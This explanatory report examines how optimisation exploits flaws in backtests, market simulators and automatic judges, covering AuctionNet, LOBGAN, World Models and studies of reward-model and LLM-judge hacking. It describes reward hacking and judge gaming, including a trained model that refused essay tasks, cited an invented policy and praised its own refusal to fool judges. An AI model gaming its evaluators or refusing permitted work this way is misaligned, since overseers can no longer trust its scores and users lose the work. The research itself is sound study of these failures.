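The two experiments are also hard to compare directly, because their orders differed in size and the simulated market was not a model of the recorded stock. Researchers can't check the results against a real market either, because they can run a simulation with and without an order, but a real trading day happens only once. They can't observe how the price would have moved if nobody had sent the order.

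### The best of many backtests

Even if a strategy trades too little to move prices, its backtest can be misleading if its developer tried many others first. Investors often judge strategies by the **Sharpe ratio**, which is the average return in excess of a safe asset's return, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy with the same expected return as the safe asset has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be higher or lower by chance.

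The same selection effect inflated the score of the best of fifty closing arguments. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu analysed it for trading strategies in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), under the name **backtest overfitting**. Suppose a developer tests N independent strategies on y years of data, and none of them has any skill. Each measured annual Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The expected value of the best one is then about

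m_N / √y

where m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, never exceeding √(2 ln N), but it has no upper limit. The table gives the Sharpe ratio that the best worthless strategy would show on average.

| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
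| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years would look respectable to most investors, but a developer could expect to find one by trying fifty useless strategies. With a thousand attempts, it would take about ten and a half years of data to bring the expected best ratio down to 1. Training an AI system can involve far more than a thousand attempts. Many will be small variations on one another, so the effective number of independent attempts is lower, but developers rarely know by how much.

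The usual remedy is to hold back part of the history and test the chosen strategy on it once. This removes the selection error, but the result is imprecise. With one year held back, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 1, so a worthless strategy would score above 1 about 16% of the time, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would score below zero equally often.

The protection weakens each time the developer reuses the held-back year. Suppose a strategy passes if its ratio in that year is above 1, and the developer replaces each failure with another candidate. If the candidates are worthless and independent, the chance that at least one of the first ten passes is 82%.

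A held-out period also cannot show how the market would have reacted to the strategy, because the orders in it are recorded too. It covers only the market conditions of those months. If a language model does the trading, its training text may describe what happened in the held-out period. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for language models that manage portfolios, treats a backtest Sharpe ratio more than about 0.2 above the live one as a sign of possible contamination of this kind.

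That threshold is useful only if the two tests cover the same period. In CLQT's tests, the backtest covered a year, while the live run covered eighteen trading days and used newer models. The benchmark therefore compares the models' decisions across the two settings rather than their returns. This was sensible because a Sharpe ratio estimated from eighteen days has a standard error of about 3.7, which is far too large to detect a difference of 0.2.

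### From backtests to real money

Live results are usually worse than backtests. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares investment strategies' live returns with their "pro-forma" returns, which are what the strategies would have earned before launch if they had existed. For strategies with at least six months of live data, volatility-adjusted returns averaged 3.6% a year before launch and 1.5% after. For those with at least twelve months, the average fell from 4.1% to 1.0%.

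If the whole pro-forma return counts as the gain, about 42% of that gain carried into live results over six months and 24% over twelve. Nearly every asset class did worse after launch, though performance fell comparatively little for hedging and defensive strategies.

Selection probably explains part of this drop, since firms are more likely to launch strategies that did well in backtests. The study reports that the drop was larger than ordinary reversion to the mean would predict. The backtests may also have understated trading costs, or market conditions may have changed. Similar strategies may have done well as a group just before launch and poorly afterward, so the study's main analysis compares each strategy with its peers. Rival investors may also have copied some strategies, but a later section covers the fall in returns after strategies become public.

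Comparing the same trading system in several settings helps separate these causes. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) reports results for four methods in backtests, in paper trading and with real money. Paper trading follows the live market but only simulates orders. The system therefore cannot have seen the outcome in advance or been chosen because it was lucky in that period, but its orders still have no effect on the market.

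Three of the four methods earned less with real money than in paper trading, and the largest gap in cumulative return was 6.38 percentage points. None of the four beat the market in live trading. On average across the methods, paper trading results were closer than backtesting results to the live results on all five performance measures.

Execution appears to explain some of the remaining gap in the study. Prices and order values differed from the intended ones by much more in live trading than in paper trading. A better simulation of order filling might correct such errors without simulated traders who think or learn. However, the study covered only four methods, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how large it would be for another system.

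*CLQT* and the crypto study belong to a growing set of live tests. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey, counts six live evaluations among fifteen benchmarks for AI trading agents. It concludes that a successful backtest is weaker evidence than a live result, because live returns also depend on factors such as liquidity, risk control and the gap between expected and actual prices. Short live tests include everything that affects real trading, but a few weeks of returns depend so much on luck that they can rarely show which of two strategies is better.

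### A market of pretrained bidders

Advertising auctions give researchers more data because a platform can hold hundreds of thousands of them a day. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated advertising market that researchers at Alibaba and Peking University built to test automatic bidders. More than 1,500 teams competed in it over four months.

In each simulated period, 48 bidding agents compete for about 500,000 chances to show a user an ad. A neural network trained on real advertising data generates the users, and another model estimates how much each user is worth to each advertiser. An agent has a fixed budget and may also have a limit on what it should pay per sale. It usually bids its estimate of the user's value multiplied by a number it can change during the period.

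Su and colleagues report one auction in which the five highest bids were 0.2845, 0.2702, 0.2154, 0.1832 and 0.1099. The top three bidders won the three advertising slots. Each owed the next-highest bid, but only if the user saw the advertisement. The user saw the first two, so those advertisers paid 0.2702 and 0.2154, and the third paid nothing. If the second bidder had offered 0.29, it would have won the top slot and paid 0.2845. The value of a bid therefore depends on 47 other bids that the bidder cannot see in advance.

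The rivals do react during a period, which has 48 steps. After each step, the agents learn the results and can adjust their bids. If the strategy under test wins many auctions in the morning, its rivals may have more money left for the afternoon. Some rivals follow simple rules for keeping their spending on schedule, while others are neural networks trained on earlier bidding.

But the rivals do not appear to learn from one period to the next. Su and colleagues trained them in advance and describe no retraining during the evaluation. The rivals therefore have fixed policies, although some adjust a good deal within one round of play, as the rock-paper-scissors program IOCAINEBOT does. A team in the competition could keep using the same trick without any rival learning to counter it.

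### How closely does AuctionNet match real data?

Su and colleagues checked the generated users against 100,000 real records. The two sets had similar distributions of gender, spending and shopping activity, with some errors in smaller groups, such as one level of the shopping site's loyalty scheme.

They also compared predicted and real advertising values, and reported that the errors were all smaller than the standard deviation of the real data. This check is hard to interpret because the paper labels the errors as mean squared errors, which are in squared units and can't be compared with a standard deviation. If the figures are actually root mean squared errors, the typical error was 87% of the standard deviation for differences between product categories and 28% for differences between times of day. In that case, the simulator captures daily patterns well but category differences poorly.

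These checks also cover only the users. A bidder's results depend just as much on the competition, and the paper does not compare the 47 rivals' bids with those of real advertisers. The simulator assumes that each agent's value estimates are correct, which removes a common source of error in real bidding.

In *AIGB-R1*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the market to train their own bidder, then compared their version with AuctionNet's published data. The lowest price needed to win an auction was on average 5% lower in their version than in the published data, and its standard deviation was 17% smaller. When they replayed complete bidding records, the simulated and published winning prices had a correlation of 0.924.

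Su and colleagues generated the published data by having simulated agents bid against one another, although Dou and colleagues call it a real-world bidding dataset. The comparison therefore shows how well one simulator reproduces another. The copy used the same auction design and rivals supplied by the original developers, but it still made winning slightly too cheap and too predictable. The error relative to a real market could be much larger, and this test cannot measure it.

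Small errors in a replayed or simulated market matter because many competing methods get similar scores. On AuctionNet's test data, Dou and colleagues' bidder scored 385, 2.4% more than the best earlier method's 376. If winning prices are too predictable, a strategy that plans its spending precisely gains more than one that keeps money in reserve for surprises.

A larger gain is harder to explain by small price errors. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started with a bidding model trained only on poor examples. It repeatedly had the model generate unusual but promising plans and trained it on the results. After three rounds, the model's AuctionNet score had risen 66%, from 65.3 to 108.4, and it did better than a similar model trained on the full dataset. A 5% error in prices probably wouldn't erase a gain of that size, but the gain could still depend on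 bidding patterns of the pretrained rivals that real advertisers don't share.

Results on benchmarks with the same name are not necessarily comparable either. Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026), in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, tested several of the same methods as Dou and colleagues. The two papers use different scales but should rank the methods similarly.

| Method | Score in Dou and colleagues | Score in Yang and colleagues |
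|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning | 171 | 30.01 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 281 | 30.45 |
| Decision Transformer | 329 | 30.81 |
| DiffBid | 152 | 31.24 |

DiffBid came last in Dou and colleagues' test, scoring less than half as much as Decision Transformer, but first in Yang and colleagues' test, where the two were nearly level. The results probably differ because the teams implemented the methods and ran the auctions differently. A developer who relied only on Dou and colleagues' paper could reject a method that Yang and colleagues found competitive.

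### Recorded bids, reacting rivals and richer rivals

Yang and colleagues also tested bidders against two kinds of opponent, much as Balch and colleagues did for stock trading. In their main test, they kept the other 47 advertisers' bids fixed. In another, they let those advertisers bid dynamically, then gave them 10% more money.

Yang and colleagues compared three approaches. At every step, their own model, GRM, predicts how costs and sales would change with the level of its bids. Decision Transformer learns from past sequences of bids and chooses bids to reach a target result. FTRL adjusts its bids in response to how the campaign is going. The last column of this table shows the scores from the column before it, reduced by the percentages that Yang and colleagues report.

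| Method | Fixed bids | Reacting rivals | Reacting rivals with 10% more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 33.88 | 33.51 | 31.1 (−7.2%) |
| Decision Transformer | 30.81 | 31.24 | 24.2 (−22.6%) |
| FTRL | not tested | 29.83 | 27.1 (−9.0%) |

Letting the rivals react changed the two available scores by less than 2%, so fixed bids were a good substitute here if the tests used comparable periods. This makes sense because one advertiser among 48 has little effect on the others' budgets. The substitution could fail for an advertiser that buys a large share of the slots, or for a company that uses one system to bid for many advertisers.

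Giving the rivals more money had a much larger effect and changed the methods' ranking. Decision Transformer beat FTRL under normal conditions but fell well behind it when rivals had more to spend. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to Decision Transformer's reliance on old data that no longer matched the market, whereas GRM kept updating its predictions. They developed GRM themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

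The richer rivals still used the same bidding methods, and their extra money was not a response to anything the tested strategy did. The falls in score therefore measure sensitivity to a change in the market, not adaptation losses. A 10% error in the simulated rivals' budgets would be enough to make the worse of Decision Transformer and FTRL look better.

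## How do optimised outputs exploit flaws in a simulator or judge?

A small error in a simulator can change which of two bidding methods looks better, even if neither was designed to exploit it. Optimisation makes this problem worse because it searches for the highest-scoring outputs, and an output can score highly by being good or by benefiting from an error in the simulator or judge.

### Why the best score is usually too high

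Suppose each output's score is its real value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55 on average. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, so the winner's real value is about 1.77.

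Choosing by score still helped, because an output picked at random would be worth 0. But a perfect scorer would have led to an output worth 2.51. A developer who believed the score would also expect twice the real value.

If σ_V and σ_e are the standard deviations of value and error, the expected value of an output with score S is

E[V | S] = S · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²)

In the example, half of a high score reflects real value. That fraction can fall as a system improves, because a system that always writes competent closing arguments produces drafts of similar real value, while the panel's errors may vary as much as before. If σ_V falls to 0.5 and σ_e stays at 1, a fifth of a high score reflects real value.

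Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones almost never occur. The table gives the winner's average score and value when the stand-in also has a flaw, so that one output in a thousand contains, by chance, something that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value.

| Outputs generated | Score, no flaw | Value, no flaw | Score, with flaw | Value, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
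| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |

Increasing the search from 100 outputs to 1,000 doubles the score but cuts the value by 40%, because the longer search has a 63% chance of finding an output that exploits the flaw. Without the flaw, a longer search always finds a better output.

Errors have **heavy tails** when very large ones are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how such errors affect training against a reward model, which learns from data to predict how much people will like an answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the system's original behaviour. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening this penalty can make the system as useful as one likes, but if they are heavy-tailed, some systems earn arbitrarily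 high reward while being no more useful than before training. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

### Noise and systematic flaws

Some of a stand-in's error is sampling noise. Simulated jurors may vote differently each time they read the same draft, and averaging over more runs reduces this noise. Other errors are systematic. If the jurors overrate a certain phrase, they will do so in every run, and averaging won't correct it.

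Suppose noise accounts for half of the error variance in the example of 100 outputs. Averaging 100 runs of the panel for each output would raise the winner's real value from 1.77 to 2.04. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 2.05, because the systematic half of the error remains.

Fresh data help in the same limited way. A second year of recorded prices will usually expose a trading strategy that was merely lucky in the first year, but it won't expose one that profits because recorded prices don't react to its trades.

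As training goes on, systematic errors in the judging matter more relative to random ones. A system can't learn to exploit random errors, because they don't repeat, but it can learn to use a phrase that the jurors overrate every time.

### A simulated order book that traders could steer

In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) examined LOBGAN, a simulated stock market. LOBGAN is a neural network that generates one order at a time from random numbers and a few features of the last 30 seconds of trading. It learned to generate orders that a second network had difficulty telling from real ones.

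The researchers distinguish two standards for such a simulator. **Realism in isolation** means the simulated market has the statistical properties of a real one when no outside trader takes part. **Interactive realism** means it also responds realistically to an outside trader's orders. Market replay is perfectly realistic in isolation but has no interactive realism.

LOBGAN's prices and volumes resembled real ones in isolation, and it also did well on a simple interactive test. When the researchers bought shares steadily for five minutes, the price rose and then kept about two thirds of its peak increase, as studies of real markets have found. Unexpectedly, however, offers to buy that waited in the order book moved the price more than actual purchases did.

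The researchers traced this partly to a feature called book imbalance, which is the number of shares that buyers want at the best buying price divided by the total number waiting at the best buying and selling prices. With 100 shares on each side it is 0.5, and an offer to buy another 200 at the best price raises it to 0.75. In real markets, a high imbalance often comes before a price rise. LOBGAN had learned this pattern but relied on it too heavily. When the researchers fed it a high value for the feature, the price drifted upwards whatever the order book contained.

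They then wrote simple strategies to exploit the simulator. Each one started and finished with no shares, so any profit was cash.

- **Moving the imbalance.** The trader kept an offer to buy 200 shares just below the best buying price, with a much smaller offer to sell on the other side. The price rose while the trader accumulated shares. After ten minutes the trader sold them all, at a cost smaller than the gain from the price rise.
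- **Naive market making.** The trader offered to buy and to sell the same number of shares, at a fixed distance from the best prices, and updated the offers every five seconds. Real market makers earn money from the gap between buying and selling prices, but they have to manage the risk of being left with shares whose price is falling. This strategy ignored that risk and still made consistent profits.
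- **Moving the reference price.** LOBGAN sets the price of each new order relative to the current best price. If the best selling price is $101 and LOBGAN generates an offer $1 above it, the offer goes in at $102. A trader who first offers a few shares at $99 makes the same offer go in at $100. The trader used this to push the price down while selling a larger number of shares, then bought them back for less.

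Another strategy pushed the price up with actual purchases but lost money, because selling the shares afterwards cost more than the price rise had earned.

The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximise its profit in LOBGAN. Its only inputs were the number of shares it held and the gap between the best buying and selling prices. When the gap was wide, it behaved like the naive market maker. When the gap was narrow and it held many shares, it placed a large offer to buy, which pushed the price up. When it owed shares, it placed a large offer to sell. It found versions of the first two strategies because they were profitable, even though it had no information about book imbalance.

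Coletta and colleagues did not test these strategies in a real market. They call the profits unrealistic mainly because such crude strategies should not earn money so easily. They also stress that the strategies are not illegal market manipulation, since every order had a reasonable chance of being filled. The result is still worrying for a developer because the agent learned to place orders that move prices, even though it had no incentive to influence real traders. It might do the same in a real market, even if doing so lost money.

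### How well did the repairs work?

The researchers built three new versions of LOBGAN and tested them against the imbalance strategy and the naive market maker.

| Version | Change | Imbalance strategy | Market maker | Realism in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Profit | Profit | Good |
| v1 | More features, such as returns over one and five minutes | Roughly breaks even | Loss | As good, with slightly better prices |
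| v2 | v1 without imbalance at the best prices | Can no longer steer the price | Slight loss | Worse, with price moves of over 20% in a day |
| v3 | v1 with imbalance measured over one to five price levels, chosen at random | Substantial loss | Substantial loss | Better than v2, with price moves of about 10% |

Adding features fixed much of the problem with no visible drawback, because the network no longer depended so heavily on book imbalance. Removing book imbalance altogether made the market less realistic, since it does help to predict prices. Randomising it gave the strongest protection against both strategies, but prices still trended too strongly.

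A loss in the simulator doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate, since good strategies might lose in it too. Coletta and colleagues prefer a simulator that is too hard to one that is too easy, and traders usually make the same choice by assuming high costs in a backtest.

The repairs left the reference price flaw in place. The researchers suggest that the simulator set prices relative to a more stable measure, but they leave the choice of measure to future work. They report no results for a new agent trained against the repaired versions. A new search might find other flaws, just as new attacks beat Go programs that had resisted known ones. The researchers propose including such a search in the simulator's training.

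### Flaws in a learned game and in rival programs

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes an earlier and more extreme case. The researchers recorded an agent playing a level of the video game Doom at random and trained a neural network to imitate the game. They then trained a second agent entirely inside the imitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that developers like such learned simulators partly because they can run faster than the original.

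The agent's task was to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps, while monsters threw fireballs. In early experiments, it found movements that stopped the imitation monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it formed. Neither works in the real game. The imitation had learned from random play, and the agent moved into situations where the imitation's predictions were poor.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the imitation more random by raising its temperature setting. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 rounds of the real game.

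| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agent with a nearly perfect simulated score had learned nothing useful. At low temperatures, where the simulator was less random, the simulated monsters never fired. With more randomness they did fire, and exploiting the simulator became unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from.

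A developer who chose an agent by its simulated score would have picked the worst one. The simulated scores also didn't show that 1.15 was the best temperature, and the researchers could identify it only by testing in the real game.

Simulated opponents can also fail through ordinary software faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student's evolutionary search found that a very distant opening move won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The trick worked in that competition because those programs were the real opponents. If they had been stand-ins for human players, the move would only have exploited a flaw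 in the simulator, and would have been close to an attack on the machine doing the scoring.

### Judges that reward empty or wrong answers

The simplest way to exploit an automatic judge requires no training. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. Yet judges preferred its answer to a baseline model's in 86.5% of comparisons on the popular benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), responses as short as "Solution" led some judges to accept up to 80% of answers that should have failed, even though the judges had the correct answers for comparison. Judges retrained to resist such tricks did much better.

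Training against a judge tends to produce more subtle failures. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how they grow. One reward model, the "gold" model, played the part of human judgement. The researchers used its ratings to train "proxy" reward models, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of choosing the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score followed

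R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them.

Newer studies use language models as judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against judges of several sizes that gave scores without reasoning first. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score from their own judge, while their scores from a stronger gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

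*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school maths problems, which have known answers. Wang trained a small model on a frozen judge's verdicts for 150 steps, then tested it on new problems. These are the results with three judges from the same family.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
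| 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The bigger judge was much harder to fool, but training against it didn't make the model more accurate either. In one wrong answer that it accepted, a larger trained model correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. This larger model improved by 5.4 points in a control experiment that rewarded correct answers directly. The small model showed no clear gain even then, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve, although the weakest judge probably did cause the steep decline.

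### Why a held-out judge can give false reassurance

A developer can check a score with a held-out stand-in, but the check is weaker when the two stand-ins share errors. The output in the earlier example scored 3.55 but was worth 1.77. A held-out stand-in with errors of the same size, unrelated to the first stand-in's, would on average score it at 1.77. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would be about 3.19. The developer would see a small drop and conclude that 90% of the gain was real, when the true figure is 50%. Using ten held-out stand-ins with the same correlation to the first would not help, because their scores would also average about 3.19.

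Liu and colleagues also trained models against judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before giving a score. This time the gold judge's scores rose throughout training, but they could be badly misleading. When the researchers read the outputs of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned a trick. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, marked the response as finished, and added a note praising its own refusal.

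This kept fooling the gold judge even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times. It also fooled GPT-4.1 in a seemingly independent check, on another benchmark with different questions. The model beat that benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing, ahead of several much stronger models, even though it refused to do its task.

Training against reasoning judges produced outputs that fooled the gold judge too, while training against a non-reasoning judge that used the gold judge's marking guidelines produced outputs that fooled only that judge. A test on ordinary answers would not have predicted this difference. The reasoning judge built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.3 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and the non-reasoning judge scored 89.7. Like realism in isolation, agreement on ordinary answers shows how a judge treats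 the outputs it usually meets, but shows little about how it treats outputs tuned to score well with it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found shared flaws in judges made by different companies. A Qwen model judged its own answers to maths problems and trained on its verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the Qwen model's wrong answers after it was trained. Acceptance rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. The Qwen model had learned to make mistakes that look plausible to language models in general.

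Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning fully before it answered. When the model could reason fully, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points, because a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers that could be approved.

### What the remedies achieve

**Ensembles** combine several stand-ins, and they help more when the stand-ins' errors are more independent. In the example of 100 outputs, averaging five stand-ins with unrelated errors would raise the winner's real value from 1.77 to 2.29. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 1.85.

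Zhou tested a strict ensemble that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, though it was still stricter than any single judge. Training directly against an ensemble did not solve the problem. Coletta and colleagues recommend testing a trading strategy in several simulators and perhaps counting only its worst result, but all their versions of the simulator share the reference price flaw, so even the worst result could overstate the strategy's performance.

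**Penalties for uncertainty** reduce an output's score when the stand-ins disagree about it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier evidence that these penalties can limit the damage from optimisation. But they don't help when the stand-ins agree on a mistake, as Zhou's three judges did on more than half of the trained model's wrong answers.

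**Randomised simulators** have some of the best results. Randomness raised the Doom agent's real score from 193 to 1,092. In LOBGAN, adding features had already removed both tested strategies' profits, and randomising the imbalance feature then made both lose substantially. Randomness makes a trick unreliable, so it should help most when the trick depends on a precise response. It would do little against a flaw that remains at every setting, such as a preference for the same phrase among all the simulated jurors on a panel.

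**Limits on optimisation** stop the search before the real value falls. Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a search should go, given the number M of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their mathematical model, the real gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the real values, and p is the chance that any given answer in the data suits a new question. Once K passes the logarithm, further search brings no guaranteed benefit and may do harm.

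They tested this by choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers, with a large reward model as the gold standard. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the amount of data, so a large increase in data gave only a modest improvement. With the smallest proxy model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than a straight line.

In Wang's experiments, real accuracy never rose by more than about 4 points at any stage of training against a judge, so stopping early would have prevented the decline without producing a much better model. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the trained model still exploited judges that did not reason.

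**Changing how the judge works** had the largest effect in these studies. Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to check the answer by recalculating. This suits maths, where the two answers can be compared. A simulated juror could also form a view of the evidence before hearing the closing argument, but it can't reject the argument just for disagreeing with that view, because the argument is supposed to change it.

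**Human spot checks** exposed the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' study. The researchers read more than 100 outputs and found invented policies in all of them, so reading a handful would have been enough. Reading 60 random outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing a trick that appears in 5% of all outputs, but only a 6% chance of seeing one that appears in one in a thousand. Reading the highest-scoring outputs works better, because a trick that raises scores will be more common among them.

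However, a reader can easily spot an invented policy but may miss a large offer to buy shares, because it looks like ordinary trading. To find flaws that are hard to recognise, developers need a trial against the real counterpart, with the results kept out of training. One hundred rounds of Doom were enough to reveal a fall in score from 2,086 to 193, but smaller differences take much more data. A developer would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer a tuned sales pitch 55% of the time rather than 50%.

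## How much value is lost once real opponents adapt?

Testing an output on real people shows a developer only how well it works before opponents have studied it. Suppose the stand-in was perfectly accurate when the developer built it, so that V_0 = S and any later loss comes from the change V_t − V_0. This loss varies widely. Published stock-picking strategies have kept roughly half of their original returns, while some computer-security defences have failed almost completely.

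### Why a true relation can stop holding

Economists met this problem when they used statistical models to advise governments. Many models of the 1960s and early 1970s implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models cannot predict the effects of a new policy, because people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect. This argument, now called the **Lucas critique**, applies even to a model that was exactly true until the policy changed.

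One of his examples, slightly simplified, concerns producers who see the price of their own goods at once but learn about prices in general only later. When their price rises more than they expected, they can't tell whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices have gone up, so they produce a little more. The percentage by which total output exceeds its trend is then

y = a(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that producers expected, and a is a positive number. Suppose a is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for decades. In years when inflation happened to reach 4%, output was 1% above trend, and an economist would find this pattern throughout the data. The government then aims for 4% every year. Once producers expect 4%, output returns to its trend and only the inflation remains.

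A fixed simulated opponent has the same limitation. It can accurately match how real opponents behaved before they faced the AI's output, but that behaviour depended on expectations that the output will change.

Lucas thought people usually adapt slowly, which helped explain why forecasters who kept adjusting their models did well over short periods. But he also gave an example in which people adapt immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax, they will at once spend a larger share of what they have left, because they know the tax will end. His critique doesn't include an estimate of how large such changes are, and Keynesian economists disputed that they explained much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

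### Buying books to pass a published rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this kind of response as a game in which one side has to move first. A school publishes an admission rule f, which gives +1 to applicants it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. An applicant with features x can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

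f(y) − c(x, y)

An applicant's payoff is 2 higher if they are accepted instead of rejected, so applicants change their features only if making the change lowers their payoff by less than 2. The school wants its decisions to be correct for the applicants' original features.

Their example of a feature is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school, but parents can increase it by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 applicants come from homes with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 books. Those with at least 50 will do well at the school, and each extra book costs 0.1.

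1. The school tests the rule "accept anyone with at least 50 books" on its records, and the rule makes no mistakes.
2. The school publishes the rule. Buying up to 19 books is worthwhile, so the 19 families with 31 to 49 books all buy enough to reach 50. The school now accepts 19 children it should have rejected, and its accuracy falls to 81%.
3. The school raises the threshold to 69. A family with 50 books will buy the 19 it needs, but a family with 49 would need 20, which isn't worth the cost. The rule is right about everyone again.

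The higher threshold restores accuracy, but the 19 qualified families with 50 to 68 books have to buy 190 useless books in total. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a similar threshold to show how gaming by others can force qualified people to make extra effort.

The repair also works only if the school knows what books cost. If the real price is 0.05, families buy up to 39 books, so 20 unqualified applicants get past the higher threshold and accuracy is only 80%. If each book costs 2 or more, nobody buys any, and the original rule keeps working after publication.

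Real applicants can change many features in many ways. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the costs of these changes take some forms, even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. For simpler costs, they give an efficient method, which they tested on spam from a Brazilian social network. The method did better than a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

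Applicants are also milder opponents than rival lawyers or traders. Once a family has enough books, it has no reason to reduce the school's accuracy any further. A prosecutor, however, gains from every further point a defence argument loses, and so has a reason to look for the most damaging response.

### What happened to 97 published stock predictors

Finance offers unusually good data on adaptation, because academics publish strategies with a date attached and prices continue to show how the strategies perform. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics of companies that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns, such as a low price relative to the value of the company's assets. For most of them, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks that should do best and selling short the fifth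 that should do worst. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.)

They compared three periods. The returns after the original sample are estimates from a regression.

| Period | Average length | Return per month | Fall from original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample but before publication | 56 months | 0.432% | 26% |
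| After publication | 156 months | 0.245% | 58% |

McLean and Pontiff use the middle period to separate overfitting from adaptation. If a predictor looked good only because academics had searched for patterns in one set of data, its return should disappear as soon as that data ends, even before anyone reads the study. If the pattern was real and investors trade it away after reading about it, the return should last until publication and then fall. They therefore take 26% as an estimate of overfitting and attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by informed investors.

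They describe 26% as an upper bound on overfitting because some investors learn of a study before a journal prints it. On average, papers appeared online about a year before publication, and trading in the relevant stocks had already increased during the middle period. This calculation counts any return that these early readers traded away as overfitting, so 32 points is a lower bound on the effect of informed trading.

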